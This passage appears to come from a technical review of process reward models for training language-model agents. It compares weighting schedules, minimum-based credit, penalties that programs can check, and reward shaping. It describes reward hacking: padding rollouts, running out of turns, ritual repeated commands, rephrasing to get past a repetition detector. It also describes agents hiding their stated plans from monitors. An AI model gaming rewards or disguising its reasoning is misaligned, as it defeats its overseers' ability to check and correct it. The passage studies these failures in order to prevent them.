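The judge's instructions suggest a reason. They give +1 for new information relevant to the task but 0 for routine file operations, and a valid output file earns nothing by itself. Suppose that at turn 30, six of eight rollouts inspect new frames and score +1, while two write their final file and score 0. Writing the file then has an A_process of −1.62, which at λ = 0.5 lowers its advantage by 0.81. Unless the rollout's outcome advantage is above 0.81, the agent learns to finish less often, even if the judge is as accurate as before. A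 substantive edit can earn +1, so some final files would avoid this penalty.

The decay followed a cubic curve. At update u, between 20 and 30,

λ = 0.5 · (1 − (u − 20)/10)³,

which gives 0.36 at update 21 and 0.06 at update 25. The highly scored step in the failed rollout above would stop being reinforced at the first update of the decay. The agent kept much of what it had learned from the judge. It looked at 130 images per rollout, compared with 144 under a fixed λ and 84 under outcome reward alone.

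Fine cuts, the longest tasks, account for almost nine-tenths of the net improvement over outcome reward alone. They took about 65 turns when the agent was trained with outcome reward alone, compared with 32 to 38 for the other task types. Zhao and colleagues suggest that long rollouts mix good and bad turns more evenly, so a single outcome score is less informative about each turn. For the untrained agent, the judge marked 17% of turns in fine cuts as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43% to 55% good and at most 12% bad in the other tasks.

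Length may be only part of the explanation. Fine cuts are also the only tasks whose outcome score comes entirely from a judge model. The two judges are different models from the Gemini family and may share some biases, so part of the gain could reflect those biases. Human ratings of the rendered trailers would help settle this.

Zhao and colleagues chose the schedule, updates 20 to 30, after seeing the fixed run's curves, and they started the decayed run from that run's checkpoint at update 20. They trained each version once. The result is good evidence that a developer who sees the problem can go back and rescue the run, but weak evidence that the same schedule would suit another agent.

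### Keeping the weight fixed

A lower fixed weight might have avoided the problem without any schedule. Jiang and Ferraro (2026), in *SCRIBE*, compared four weights for a 4-billion-parameter agent. Their PRM is also a prompted judge, GPT-5-mini. A small router model matches each part of a rollout to a known skill, and the judge then marks that part from 0 to 3 against a checklist for the skill. The total reward is w times the process reward plus 1 − w times the outcome reward:

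| Test | w = 0.1 | w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.1 | 95.8 | 91.0 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.7 | 63.3 | 51.7 | 33.4 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 33.3 | 51.3 | 36.1 | 29.9 |

The agent scored 33.0 on BFCL before training. Training with a weight of 0.1 barely improved that score, and a weight of 0.7 lowered it. With the same judge but no checklists, the agent reached 44.6, more than SCRIBE achieved at any weight except 0.3. On this test, a badly chosen weight lowered the score more than removing the checklists, which are SCRIBE's main idea.

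Such a sharp peak is surprising, and the 0.3 setting looks best on the same tests used for the paper's main results, so the real difference may be smaller. The paper also has no run with outcome reward alone. Jiang and Ferraro update the checklists every 1,000 training steps, so their PRM is not entirely frozen.

This weight also works differently from λ. SCRIBE averages the process scores over the whole rollout, so the weight affects how rollouts rank against each other, not how credit is divided among the steps within them. If process scores run from 0 to 1, a failed rollout outscores a successful one only if its process score is more than (1 − w)/w higher. That requires a lead of about 0.43 at w = 0.7 and is impossible at w = 0.5 or below. Failed rollouts outscoring successful ones may explain the poor results at 0.7, though not the drop between 0.3 and 0.5.

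Ding, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, combine outcomes with a learned PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, on mathematics problems. They describe the method as aligning process reward with outcome reward. In practice, it rescales each step score r and then shifts all the scores in a solution by the same amount:

A = (r − 0.5)/0.289 + (outcome − group's mean outcome).

The constants are the mean and standard deviation of a score spread evenly between 0 and 1. If outcomes are 0 or 1 and half the group succeeds, a failed solution gets a shift of −0.5. Any step in it that scores above 0.64 still becomes more likely. Even if seven of eight attempts succeed, a step in the failed one only has to score above 0.75 to become more likely. The outcome therefore has less influence here than in the video-editing study at λ = 0.5.

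PRPO raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500 to 64.4%, from 61.2% with ordinary GRPO. The gain is 16 problems out of 500, roughly one standard error. When Ding and colleagues trained a larger model on process reward alone, its answers shrank to short, meaningless strings, so even this modest outcome term seems to have been important. The results also depend heavily on where PRPO divides the text. Cutting it at five points where the model was most uncertain about the next word gave the 64.4%, while evenly spaced cuts gave 29.8% and random cuts 2.4%. Agents largely avoid this problem because their steps already end in a tool call or message.

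### Changing the weight during training

*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern as the video-editing study, but with a much simpler process reward. Its method, SPEAR, has no PRM. It gives an agent 0.1 for each valid tool call, up to a total of 1, and an outcome reward of +1 for success or −1 for failure.

The reward was tested on a 32-billion-parameter agent that solves mathematics problems by writing and running code. Without a reward for tool calls, the agent's early code often failed, and it soon stopped writing code and reasoned in text instead. With a constant reward, it learned to use the tool, but then made so many calls that it ran out of context before answering, and accuracy fell. Valid calls are counted the same way throughout training, so a stale reward can't have caused this decline.

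SPEAR therefore multiplies the tool-call reward by

μ = ½(1 + cos(πt/T)),

where t is the training step and T is the length of the decay, for example 200 steps. The effect is easiest to see as a price. Success is worth 2 points more than failure, and ten tool calls are worth μ. An agent can therefore gain reward by making ten useless calls as long as they lower its chance of success by less than μ/2:

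| Training step | μ | Loss of success that ten useless calls can pay for |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50 percentage points |
| 100 | 0.5 | 25 points |
| 150 | 0.15 | 7 points |
| 200 | 0 | none |

The scheduled tool-call reward had mixed results. SPEAR also trains the agent on its own earlier successes, and adding the reward to this training raised a small agent's success in ALFWorld from 77.3% to 88.9%. For a larger agent trained with GiGPO on WebShop, adding the reward lowered success from 87.5% to 83.8%. A similar drop reported for the larger agent in ALFWorld may be a copying error, because the scores listed for it without the reward match a smaller agent's on every type of task.

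Calendar dates can be avoided altogether if the reward comes from a reliable check. Chen, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *ChipSeek*, train models to write Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Their process rewards are also simple rules: a response earns credit for following the required format, for compiling, and for describing a circuit that can be built. The weight α of each reward falls as the model masters the check:

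new α = b · (old α) + (1 − b) · (1 − success rate),

where b, between 0 and 1, smooths the changes. If 40% of responses compile, the weight moves towards 0.6. At 95% it moves towards 0.05, and the score for a correct and efficient circuit dominates. ChipSeek's circuits were faster than those from ordinary GRPO, but the comparison changed other parts of the training too, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the moving weight. The models also wrote each design in a single response, not over many turns.

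The rule only partly carries over to a PRM. If the PRM's mean score replaces the success rate, a policy that learns to score 0.95 on every step cuts the weight to 0.05, which removes most of the exploit's effect. But an exploit that raises the mean from 0.4 to 0.6 only lowers the weight from 0.6 to 0.4. A PRM that tends to give low scores would also keep a high weight even after the agent had become good at the task.

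Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, use neither a PRM nor a fixed check. Their search agents summarise their own history when it grows too long and cite the turns that held important evidence. The program then looks for similar turns in other attempts at the same task. If at least two successful attempts cite a turn and no failed one does, the turn gets extra credit. If at least two failed attempts cite it and no successful one does, it gets extra blame. The advantage of each turn is

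A = w · A_outcome,

where w is 1 or more. The weight for repeated failures starts high, to discourage searches that keep failing, and falls later to leave room for exploration.

Unlike adding, multiplying by an allowed weight can't make a negative A_outcome positive. In the failed rollout with A_outcome = −1, for example, a weight of 2 gives −2. A flattering citation therefore can't reinforce a step in a failed rollout, but a good step there can't earn positive credit either. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions, Yin and colleagues' method beat the strongest other method by 8.5 points with an 8-billion-parameter agent and 5.6 points with a 32-billion-parameter one. With 83 questions in the test, those leads are about seven and five questions. They also reflect the whole method, not just the falling penalty.

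### Letting the outcome decide when the PRM counts

Another option is to give the process reward only when the final result is right, as OpenReward does. Suppose an agent succeeds 60% of the time with a mean process score of 0.4, and an exploit would raise the score to 0.9 but lower success to 40%. If the process reward has weight λ = 0.5 and is always added to the outcome reward, the mean total is 0.60 + 0.20 = 0.80 without the exploit and 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 with it, so the exploit increases the total reward. If only successes receive process reward, and the mean process score is the same in successes and failures, the totals are 0.6 × 1.20 = 0.72 without the exploit and 0.4 × 1.45 = 0.58 with it, so the exploit lowers the total reward.

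This rule would have removed the incentive to run out of turns in the video-editing tasks. But it gives no credit to good steps in failed rollouts, which Fan and colleagues found to be common. Agents that rarely succeed, which need guidance most, therefore get very little process reward.

VeriGate covers that case by using the PRM only when a group's eight rollouts all fail or all succeed, since every outcome advantage is then zero. The PRM's weight therefore changes with the agent's ability, without a schedule. At a success rate of 10%, 43% of groups need the PRM, but at 50% almost none do.

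The PRM also comes back into use at high success rates, because the outcome reward can't separate attempts that all succeed. Implicit PRMs run short of pairs at this stage for the same reason. Nearly all the tied groups are now complete successes, so the PRM can only reward differences in how the agent succeeded. A developer who doesn't want that can restrict the PRM to groups in which every attempt fails, but its errors are most dangerous there because there is no successful attempt to check them against. The rule also has little effect when outcomes are graded on a fine scale, as many of the video scores were, because exact ties are then rare.

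The other methods differ in what produces their step scores and in whether a failed rollout can earn positive credit:

| Method | Source of the process signal | Can it reinforce a step in a failed rollout? |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Prompted judge | Yes, one step at a time |
| Jiang and Ferraro | Prompted judge with checklists | Only together with the rest of the rollout |
| Ding and colleagues | Learned PRM | Yes, one step at a time |
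| Qin and colleagues | Count of valid tool calls | Only together with the rest of the rollout |
| Chen and colleagues | Format, compiler and synthesis checks | Only together with the rest of the response |
| Yin and colleagues | The agent's own citations | No |

Only one of the six uses a learned PRM, and it was tested on mathematics. The evidence for reducing the weight on process reward over time comes from rewards produced by a prompted judge or simple rules.

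### The case for outcome reward alone

If the process weight should end at zero, a developer might ask whether it should ever be above zero. Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is secretly a process reward model*, prove that under mild assumptions GRPO with outcome rewards already contains a Monte Carlo estimate of a process reward.

Suppose that in a group of eight attempts at the tower question, four begin with a search and three of those succeed, while the other four begin with an answer from memory and one succeeds. Each success has an advantage of 0.94 and each failure −0.94. The average advantage is (3 × 0.94 − 0.94)/4 = +0.47 for the attempts that begin with a search and −0.47 for those that begin with an answer from memory. The difference reflects how often each opening led to success under the current policy. These averages are an implicit process reward that needs no labels and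 can't become outdated, because every batch of rollouts produces new values.

However, it works only for steps that several rollouts share. Once an agent's rollouts diverge, each later turn belongs to only one rollout and receives that rollout's outcome as its credit. In the earlier example, only 3% of pairs of rollouts still shared a state after five turns, so in a fine cut of 65 turns, almost every turn would receive the same credit as the others in its rollout. This fits the video-editing results, where outcome reward alone raised scores by 0.15 or more on the three shorter task types but by only 0.05 on fine cuts.

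*Explore more, drift less* (Pu et al., 2026) argues that outcome reward can suffice even for long tasks if the agent explores widely enough. The video-editing study doesn't refute this, because every reward-based run used eight rollouts per task. A fair test would spend the judge's cost on more rollouts instead. The judge runs about 2,300 times per update (128 rollouts of 60 turns, with three judgments of every ten-turn window), and each judgment can include up to 16 images. The published comparison doesn't show whether spending the same money on extra rollouts would have produced a better agent.

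Outcome reward can also fail during exploration. Qin and colleagues' agent stopped using its code tool because early attempts went badly. Once an agent stops writing code, further rollouts provide little information about how to write it well. A temporary process reward kept the agent trying the tool until it became useful. This result supports using process reward early in training, but it isn't a reason to keep it later.

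More detailed feedback can make an agent perform worse. Zhao and colleagues also trained the agent to imitate, word by word, a copy of the original model that had extra information. The agent's final score was 0.277 when the copy had the reference answers, which is about the same as with no training, and 0.044 when the copy had suggestions for each turn.

For tasks of a few dozen turns or fewer, outcome reward alone is a strong baseline that any PRM should have to beat. In the video-editing study, outcome reward alone scored highest on two of the three shorter task types. In Ma and colleagues' tests of short searches, three plausible step rewards did slightly worse than no step reward.

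### Setting the decay from monitoring

It is safer to lower λ in response to the signals already described (process reward and held-out success on the same rollouts, and the share of truncated rollouts) than on a fixed schedule, because the next run may not go wrong at the same point as the last. One workable rule is to keep λ constant while success is rising. If process reward rises over two checks while success does not, or if truncation clearly increases, the developer halves λ at each check and sets it to zero once it drops below 0.05.

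The checks must be frequent enough to catch a decline before training ends. Zhao and colleagues ran their validation tasks every ten updates. Outcome reward in the fixed run began to fall after update 30, so a rule that waits for two bad checks would have acted at about update 50, when training was over. Truncation gives a faster warning because the program can count it in every training batch. With 128 rollouts per update, a rise from 1.5% to 10% means 13 truncated rollouts instead of 2, which is easy to notice. A fall in success from 40% to 35% is harder to detect because it is only about one standard error in a batch of that size.

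Reducing λ doesn't undo what the agent has learned, so when the signals turn bad, the developer should return to the last checkpoint before they did and continue with a lower weight. Zhao and colleagues' decayed run did much the same, restarting from update 20 of a run that later failed. They saved checkpoints every two updates, so a developer with the same settings could choose the restart point to within two updates.

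If the signals are ambiguous, the developer can run a short experiment to test whether the process reward still helps. Starting from the same checkpoint, they train one copy with the current λ and another with λ = 0 for five or ten updates, then compare the copies' success rates on held-out tasks. At a success rate of about 40%, each copy needs roughly 770 independent test rollouts for a difference of 5 percentage points to equal two standard errors. If the copy trained without process reward does as well, there is no reason to keep running the judge.

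It is tempting to automate all this by tying λ to success, as ChipSeek ties its weights to each check. For example, λ could start at 0.5 and fall in proportion until it reaches zero at a success rate of 60%:

λ = 0.5 · (1 − success/0.6).

At 30% success, λ is 0.25. If the policy begins to exploit the PRM and success drops to 15%, the formula raises λ to 0.375, which increases the reward for the exploit. Computing λ from the highest success rate so far, instead of the current one, prevents this increase. λ should then rise again only after the PRM is refreshed, and only if the new PRM does well in an audit on the current policy's steps.

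Some habits learned from the process reward will remain even at λ = 0, because the outcome reward removes only those that reduce success. After the decay, the video agent still made almost twice as many tool calls as the agent trained on outcomes alone. If calls are slow or expensive, the outcome reward has to penalize them.

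## Limiting what a wrong score can earn

Lowering the process weight shrinks every step score, right or wrong. A developer can also keep the weight unchanged and limit the damage from wrong scores by restricting how far the policy can move, how step scores combine, or the PRM's input. Each of these measures also limits some correct scores.

### Staying close to the policy the PRM knows

In each round of Choudhury's method, the policy maximises

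average PRM score − β · KL(π ‖ π_prev),

where π_prev is the previous round's policy, whose rollouts trained the PRM. He compares the rule with conservative policy iteration, an older method that keeps each change to the policy small enough for its reward estimates to stay valid.

From the second round on, penalizing distance from the latest policy, π_prev, differs from penalizing distance from the original model. Suppose the original model answered a certain kind of question from memory 30% of the time, and training has since cut this to 0.1%. The newest PRM's training data then contains very few such answers. If the penalty measured distance from the original model, going back to 30% would incur no penalty. Measured from π_prev, the same change has a KL divergence of 1.46. The penalty should be high where the PRM has little data, so the reference has to be π_prev.

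The penalty also limits how far any scoring error can shift the policy in one round. If scores lie between 0 and 1, training can multiply the odds of one step over another by at most e^(1/β). A β of about 0.43 keeps that factor to 10. The penalty slows good steps too. At that β, a step that the policy takes 20% of the time, and that is correctly scored 0.4 above the alternatives, rises only to 39% in one round. It reaches 80% after two more rounds, each with a new reference. An overrated step with the same lead in score would rise just as fast unless retraining the PRM corrects its score, so developers should move the reference only when they also refresh the PRM.

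A small average divergence can hide a large change in a few situations:

| Change in the policy | Share of situations affected | KL divergence there | Average over all situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| An over-rated step rises from 1% to 60% | 5% | 2.09 | 0.10 |
| One of two harmless wordings rises from 50% to 72% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A rare step can also become much more common within a single situation while the KL divergence stays small. If an agent goes from cancelling another customer's booking once in 2,000 tries to once in 100, the divergence is only 0.02.

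A direct remedy is to stop reinforcing any tool call that has become, say, 20 times as likely as it was under π_prev. PPO's clipping doesn't do this, because it compares the policy only with the version just before the current update. If a call became 20% more likely with each update, it would be almost 1,500 times as likely after 40 updates. The limit should apply only to the tool call, because small changes compound over long reasoning text. If each of 200 tokens becomes 2% more likely, the whole text becomes 52 times as likely.

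Penalizing the policy for moving away from π_prev doesn't make a bad PRM safe. Choudhury trained an agent with this kind of penalty, and its success rate still fell from 82% to 70% in one run.

### Taking the minimum instead of the sum

Three steps that each score 0.6 add up to 1.8, and six add up to 3.6, so a policy that maximises the sum gains by adding steps. The minimum is 0.6 in both cases. Developers already often use the minimum to rank finished solutions in best-of-N, and Cheng and colleagues brought it into training. If step w has the lowest score, r_w, then

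credit of step t = r_w if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

In the rollout from which the policy learned to plan without solving, the lowest score was −0.70, at the seventh of nine steps. This rule assigns a credit of −0.70 to each of steps one to seven and 0 to the last two, so the credit for the first planning step falls from +2.54 to −0.70.

In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score r_i by the weight

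exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T),

and then add up the results as usual. When T is small, nearly all the weight goes to the lowest score. At their setting of T = 0.1, the first planning step gets −0.66, close to the exact minimum. Nothing else in the training program has to change.

They trained three base models with this rule. The figures are average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Before training | Answer checks only | PRM only | PRM, plus checks on a tenth of the problems |
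|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 43.8 | 45.6 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 48.3 | 49.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.6 | 40.3 | 43.3 |

The combination did best every time, but its 53.3% average depends heavily on one small benchmark. On AMC23, which has 40 problems, the combined method scored 82.5% and the other two scored 60.0%, a difference of nine problems. On the other four benchmarks, all three methods averaged between 45.3% and 46.0%. The PRM more clearly improved training speed: training with it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% as many steps as training on answer checks alone.

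The results for the PRM alone come from the best checkpoint of each run, before the policy hacked the reward. A developer needs ground-truth answers to find that checkpoint. Even with answer checks on a tenth of the problems, training on summed scores collapsed at step 25, the same step as without them.

Using the minimum step reward did not prevent other hacks, including meaningless replies, answers written as a single step, and repetition. It even encourages stopping early, because removing steps from the end of a rollout can never lower its minimum. The three planning steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. An agent could avoid a low score by stopping before a difficult tool call, so it needs an outcome reward that penalizes stopping early.

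Noise in the PRM's scores also lowers the reward for long rollouts. Suppose every step is worth 0.6 and the PRM's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The expected minimum is 0.52 for three steps, 0.47 for six and 0.37 for 64. The agent then loses reward for taking more steps, even when all of them are equally good. Recovery also goes unrewarded. If a web agent's worst step is clicking the wrong button, all its later steps get a credit of 0, however well it repairs the mistake.

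### Penalties that a program can check

An agent can't earn extra reward from a penalty that can only subtract. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) use such a penalty in *Lean4AgenticRL* to train agents that fix software and carry out command-line tasks. The agent first writes a plan, and a language model later divides the rollout into stages, such as reproducing a bug or testing a repair. Each stage gets +1 if it met its goal and −1 if it didn't. Programs check the goals they can, partly in Lean 4, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, and a judge model decides the rest.

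The agent can fool the judge with rituals, for example by running the same test several times to look persistent. Wang and colleagues therefore flag six kinds of step by program. The right-hand column gives invented examples of sensible steps that the same rules might catch:

| Flagged step | Sensible step that might also be flagged |
|---|---|
| The third run in a row of the same command | Checking whether a slow server has started |
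| A command that does nothing or only waits | Waiting for a program to finish building |
| A command that only prints fixed text | Labelling the output of a long test |
| A script that only prints fixed text | Checking that a programming language is installed |
| A turn without a tool call before the end | Thinking through a confusing error message |
| Repeating a command within a stage when nothing has changed | Retrying a download after a network failure |

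An outcome is worth +1 or −1, and a flagged step can get at most −1:

| Rollout | Stage | Reward for an ordinary step | Reward for a flagged step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | goal met | 1.5 | −1 |
| Success | goal missed | 0.5 | −1 |
| Failure | goal met | −0.8 | −1 |
| Failure | goal missed | −1.2 | −1.2 |

The penalty is severe in a successful rollout. In a failed rollout, it is mild in completed stages and zero in failed ones. Wang and colleagues use the stage scores and penalties only when all attempts at a task fail or at least 75% succeed. Otherwise, every step gets only the outcome reward.

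The stage score changes the reward by only 0.2 in a failed rollout, but normalisation can undo this limit. Suppose all attempts at a task fail, and half the steps in a stage get −0.8 while the other half get −1.2. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into +1 and −1. A wrong verdict from the judge then has as much influence as a real difference in outcome would. To keep the limit, the developer has to apply it after normalisation.

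To test the penalty, Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter agent for 30 steps with and without it. The agent resolved 44.0% of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified before training, 56.0% after training with the penalty and 49.4% after training without it. The 6.6-point difference is about two standard errors. The agent's behaviour gives stronger evidence. Repeated commands almost disappeared with the penalty but rose 66.8% above the untrained model's level without it. Removing the penalty also led to 18.7% more tool calls.

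The programs catch only what their authors thought of. The policy that Cheng and colleagues trained got past a repetition detector by repeating itself in different words, and a search agent could do the same by rephrasing a useless query. The judge also still makes errors. A stronger model rechecked 5,912 of its stage verdicts and found 4.84% of them wrong. The agent can exploit only the verdicts that were too generous, but this figure also includes those that were too harsh.

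### Rewards that cancel over a rollout

Potential-based shaping goes further and makes it impossible to profit from padding. The developer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, that gives every state a number. Each step then earns an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the state before the step, s′ the state after it, and γ the discount on later rewards. Without discounting (γ = 1), the intermediate values cancel, and a whole rollout earns Φ(last state) − Φ(first state). If Φ is zero whenever a rollout ends, the total is −Φ(first state), whatever the agent does. The extra reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged, even if Φ is badly wrong. With discounting, the same holds if the outcome reward uses the same γ.

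For example, suppose Φ rates every state with an open PDF at 0.9 when it should be 0.5. Opening a PDF earns the agent an undeserved 0.4, but it loses this by the end of the rollout. If the reward were the PRM's score itself, the agent could collect the extra 0.4 on every turn that a PDF is open.

Most PRM rewards don't meet the condition, because they add the scores directly and no later term subtracts them. A reward based on changes in the score can also fail. If a rollout runs out of turns in a state that the PRM scores at 0.8, the agent keeps the 0.8 unless the program sets the final potential to zero. Normalising the rewards at each turn, replacing their sum with their minimum, or dropping negative values also stops them from cancelling. Crediting each step only with its own F has the same effect, because the step's credit then leaves out the later losses it causes.

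This protection also limits how much a good potential can help. If training credits each step with all later rewards and γ = 1, the step's credit is the outcome minus Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in a given state, so it acts only as a baseline, like V(s) in PPO. A good potential can speed up training by reducing noise, but it can't make the agent prefer anything that the outcome reward wouldn't.

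### Blending in a fixed reference policy

Choudhury's blended score, 0.5·Q^π + 0.5·A^μ, contains almost the same formula. He calculates the advantage under the reference policy μ as

A^μ(s, a) = r(s, a) + γV^μ(s′) − V^μ(s),

which is the outcome reward plus a shaping reward with V^μ as the potential. But his PRM uses the blend to rank the actions within one state, so nothing cancels and the reference can change which action wins. That influence is what steadies training when the estimate of Q^π is poor.

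In the earlier ranking example, two actions differed by 0.1, and a PRM whose independent errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 ordered them correctly 64% of the time. Averaging each PRM score with a reference value that has a standard error of 0.05 raises this to 75%, if the actions differ by the same amount under the reference policy.

The household agent trained with the blend reached 82%, against 65% for the reference, so copying the reference would not have been enough to get that result. The agent trained without the blend had also learned from the reference's rollouts before reinforcement learning began, but the reference had no influence after that, so the agent's success halved before recovering.

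The steadiness required seven times as many rollouts for the reference's values as for the agent's own. Choudhury did not train a PRM on equally many of the agent's own rollouts, so the extra data may explain part of the gain.

Giving the reference too much weight can also hold the agent back. Suppose the agent now succeeds 80% of the time when it searches and 40% when it answers from memory, while the reference succeeds 30% and 40% of the time. If the PRM estimates the agent's new success rates correctly, the blended score is higher for searching as long as the reference has less than 80% of the weight. At 100%, the method becomes a form of imitation learning where the agent chooses whatever would work best if the reference took over afterwards.

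### Lower scores where the PRM is unsure

Blending needs a second policy. Another way to be cautious is to use several estimates from the same PRM and trust the lower ones more. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* does this in a method called BayesianPRM, which attaches several scoring heads to one language model. A small network, trained on labelled steps that the heads didn't learn from, predicts how reliable each head is for the step in question. The method then adjusts these weights:

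new weight ∝ old weight × exp(−score/c),

where a smaller c gives more weight to the low scores.

Suppose an agent can use a familiar tool or a new one. All three heads score the familiar tool at 0.6, and they score the new one at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5. With equal weights, the new tool averages 0.67, so the agent chooses it. With c = 0.2, the new tool's score falls to 0.57 and the agent chooses the familiar one. This protects the agent if 0.9 was a mistake, but makes it miss a better action if 0.9 was right. If all three heads wrongly scored the new tool at 0.9, its score would stay at 0.9, because the method lowers a score only where the heads disagree.

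In tests on questions that combine text and images, BayesianPRM reduced the average squared error in predicted success rates from 0.209 with a standard PRM to 0.173. Accuracy in choosing among 16 answers averaged 56.5% with BayesianPRM, 55.0% with the standard PRM and 54.3% with a majority vote. Without the shift towards lower scores, BayesianPRM's accuracy was about 0.8 points lower. The accuracy gains came from choosing among finished answers, and training an agent on the scores would put much more optimization pressure on them.

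The method also assumes that the PRM's scores are too high, because it targets PRMs whose labels came from a stronger policy than the one they now score. In agent training, the policy usually gets stronger after the PRM has learned from it, so old scores for useful steps may be too low, like the 0.3 for searching. Lowering them further would make that error worse. The shift is therefore safer as protection against rare steps that one head scores too high than as a general correction for stale scores.

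### What the PRM should read

A developer can also limit what the policy can exploit by hiding some of the policy's text from the PRM. In Choudhury's household tasks, each action contains reasoning and a command, and the PRM scores them together. The reasoning helps explain an unusual command, but the agent can raise its score by writing more persuasively without choosing a better command.

Rewarding good-looking reasoning can also make an agent harder to supervise. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), monitoring depends on how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI therefore tests how easy its models are to monitor during training and before deployment.

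When the travel agent plans to free up a seat by cancelling another customer's booking, the PRM might give a low score to the sentence that states the plan. The agent can then raise its score by dropping the plan or by just leaving out the sentence. If the PRM reads only the tool calls and database changes, leaving out the sentence doesn't raise the score. The agent then has no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning, which the monitor can still read.

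Hiding the reasoning from the PRM makes the score depend on what the agent did rather than on how well it described its intentions. Training still changes the reasoning, because the reasoning and the tool call belong to the same step, and a good score for the call makes both more likely.

The choice of input affects which mistakes the PRM can catch:

| The PRM reads | It can check | The policy may still exploit |
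|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and call | Whether the call fits the stated plan | Persuasive wording |
| Call and result | Whether the call worked and found something new | Useful calls whose results it then ignores |
| Call, result and next call | Whether the agent acted on the result | A next call that only appears to use the result |
| State of the environment before and after | What the call changed | Changes that the record leaves out |

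If the PRM does read the agent's words, it needs evidence for them. Wang and colleagues instruct their judge to separate claims from observed results, so that a statement that the tests passed doesn't count as proof that they ran. In one published case, all three runs of the judge approved a stage, but the program changed the verdicts to negative because it found the cited evidence only in later steps. Two of the runs had cited a line from within the stage, but the shortened record omitted that line. Reading more text can also cause errors. The judge receives rollouts in chunks of 16,384 tokens, and missing context was the most common cause of its wrong verdicts.

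Before training, a developer can measure how much the wording of the agent's reasoning affects the PRM's scores. One way is to collect 200 pairs of attempts that make the same call in the same state but give different reasons, then have the PRM score each call with both sets of reasons. If the scores often differ by 0.2, the agent can gain that much reward by changing only its stated reasons. The developer can also have the PRM score the same steps with the reasoning removed, then compare the rankings with the results of fresh continuations to see how much accuracy would be lost by hiding the reasoning from the PRM.
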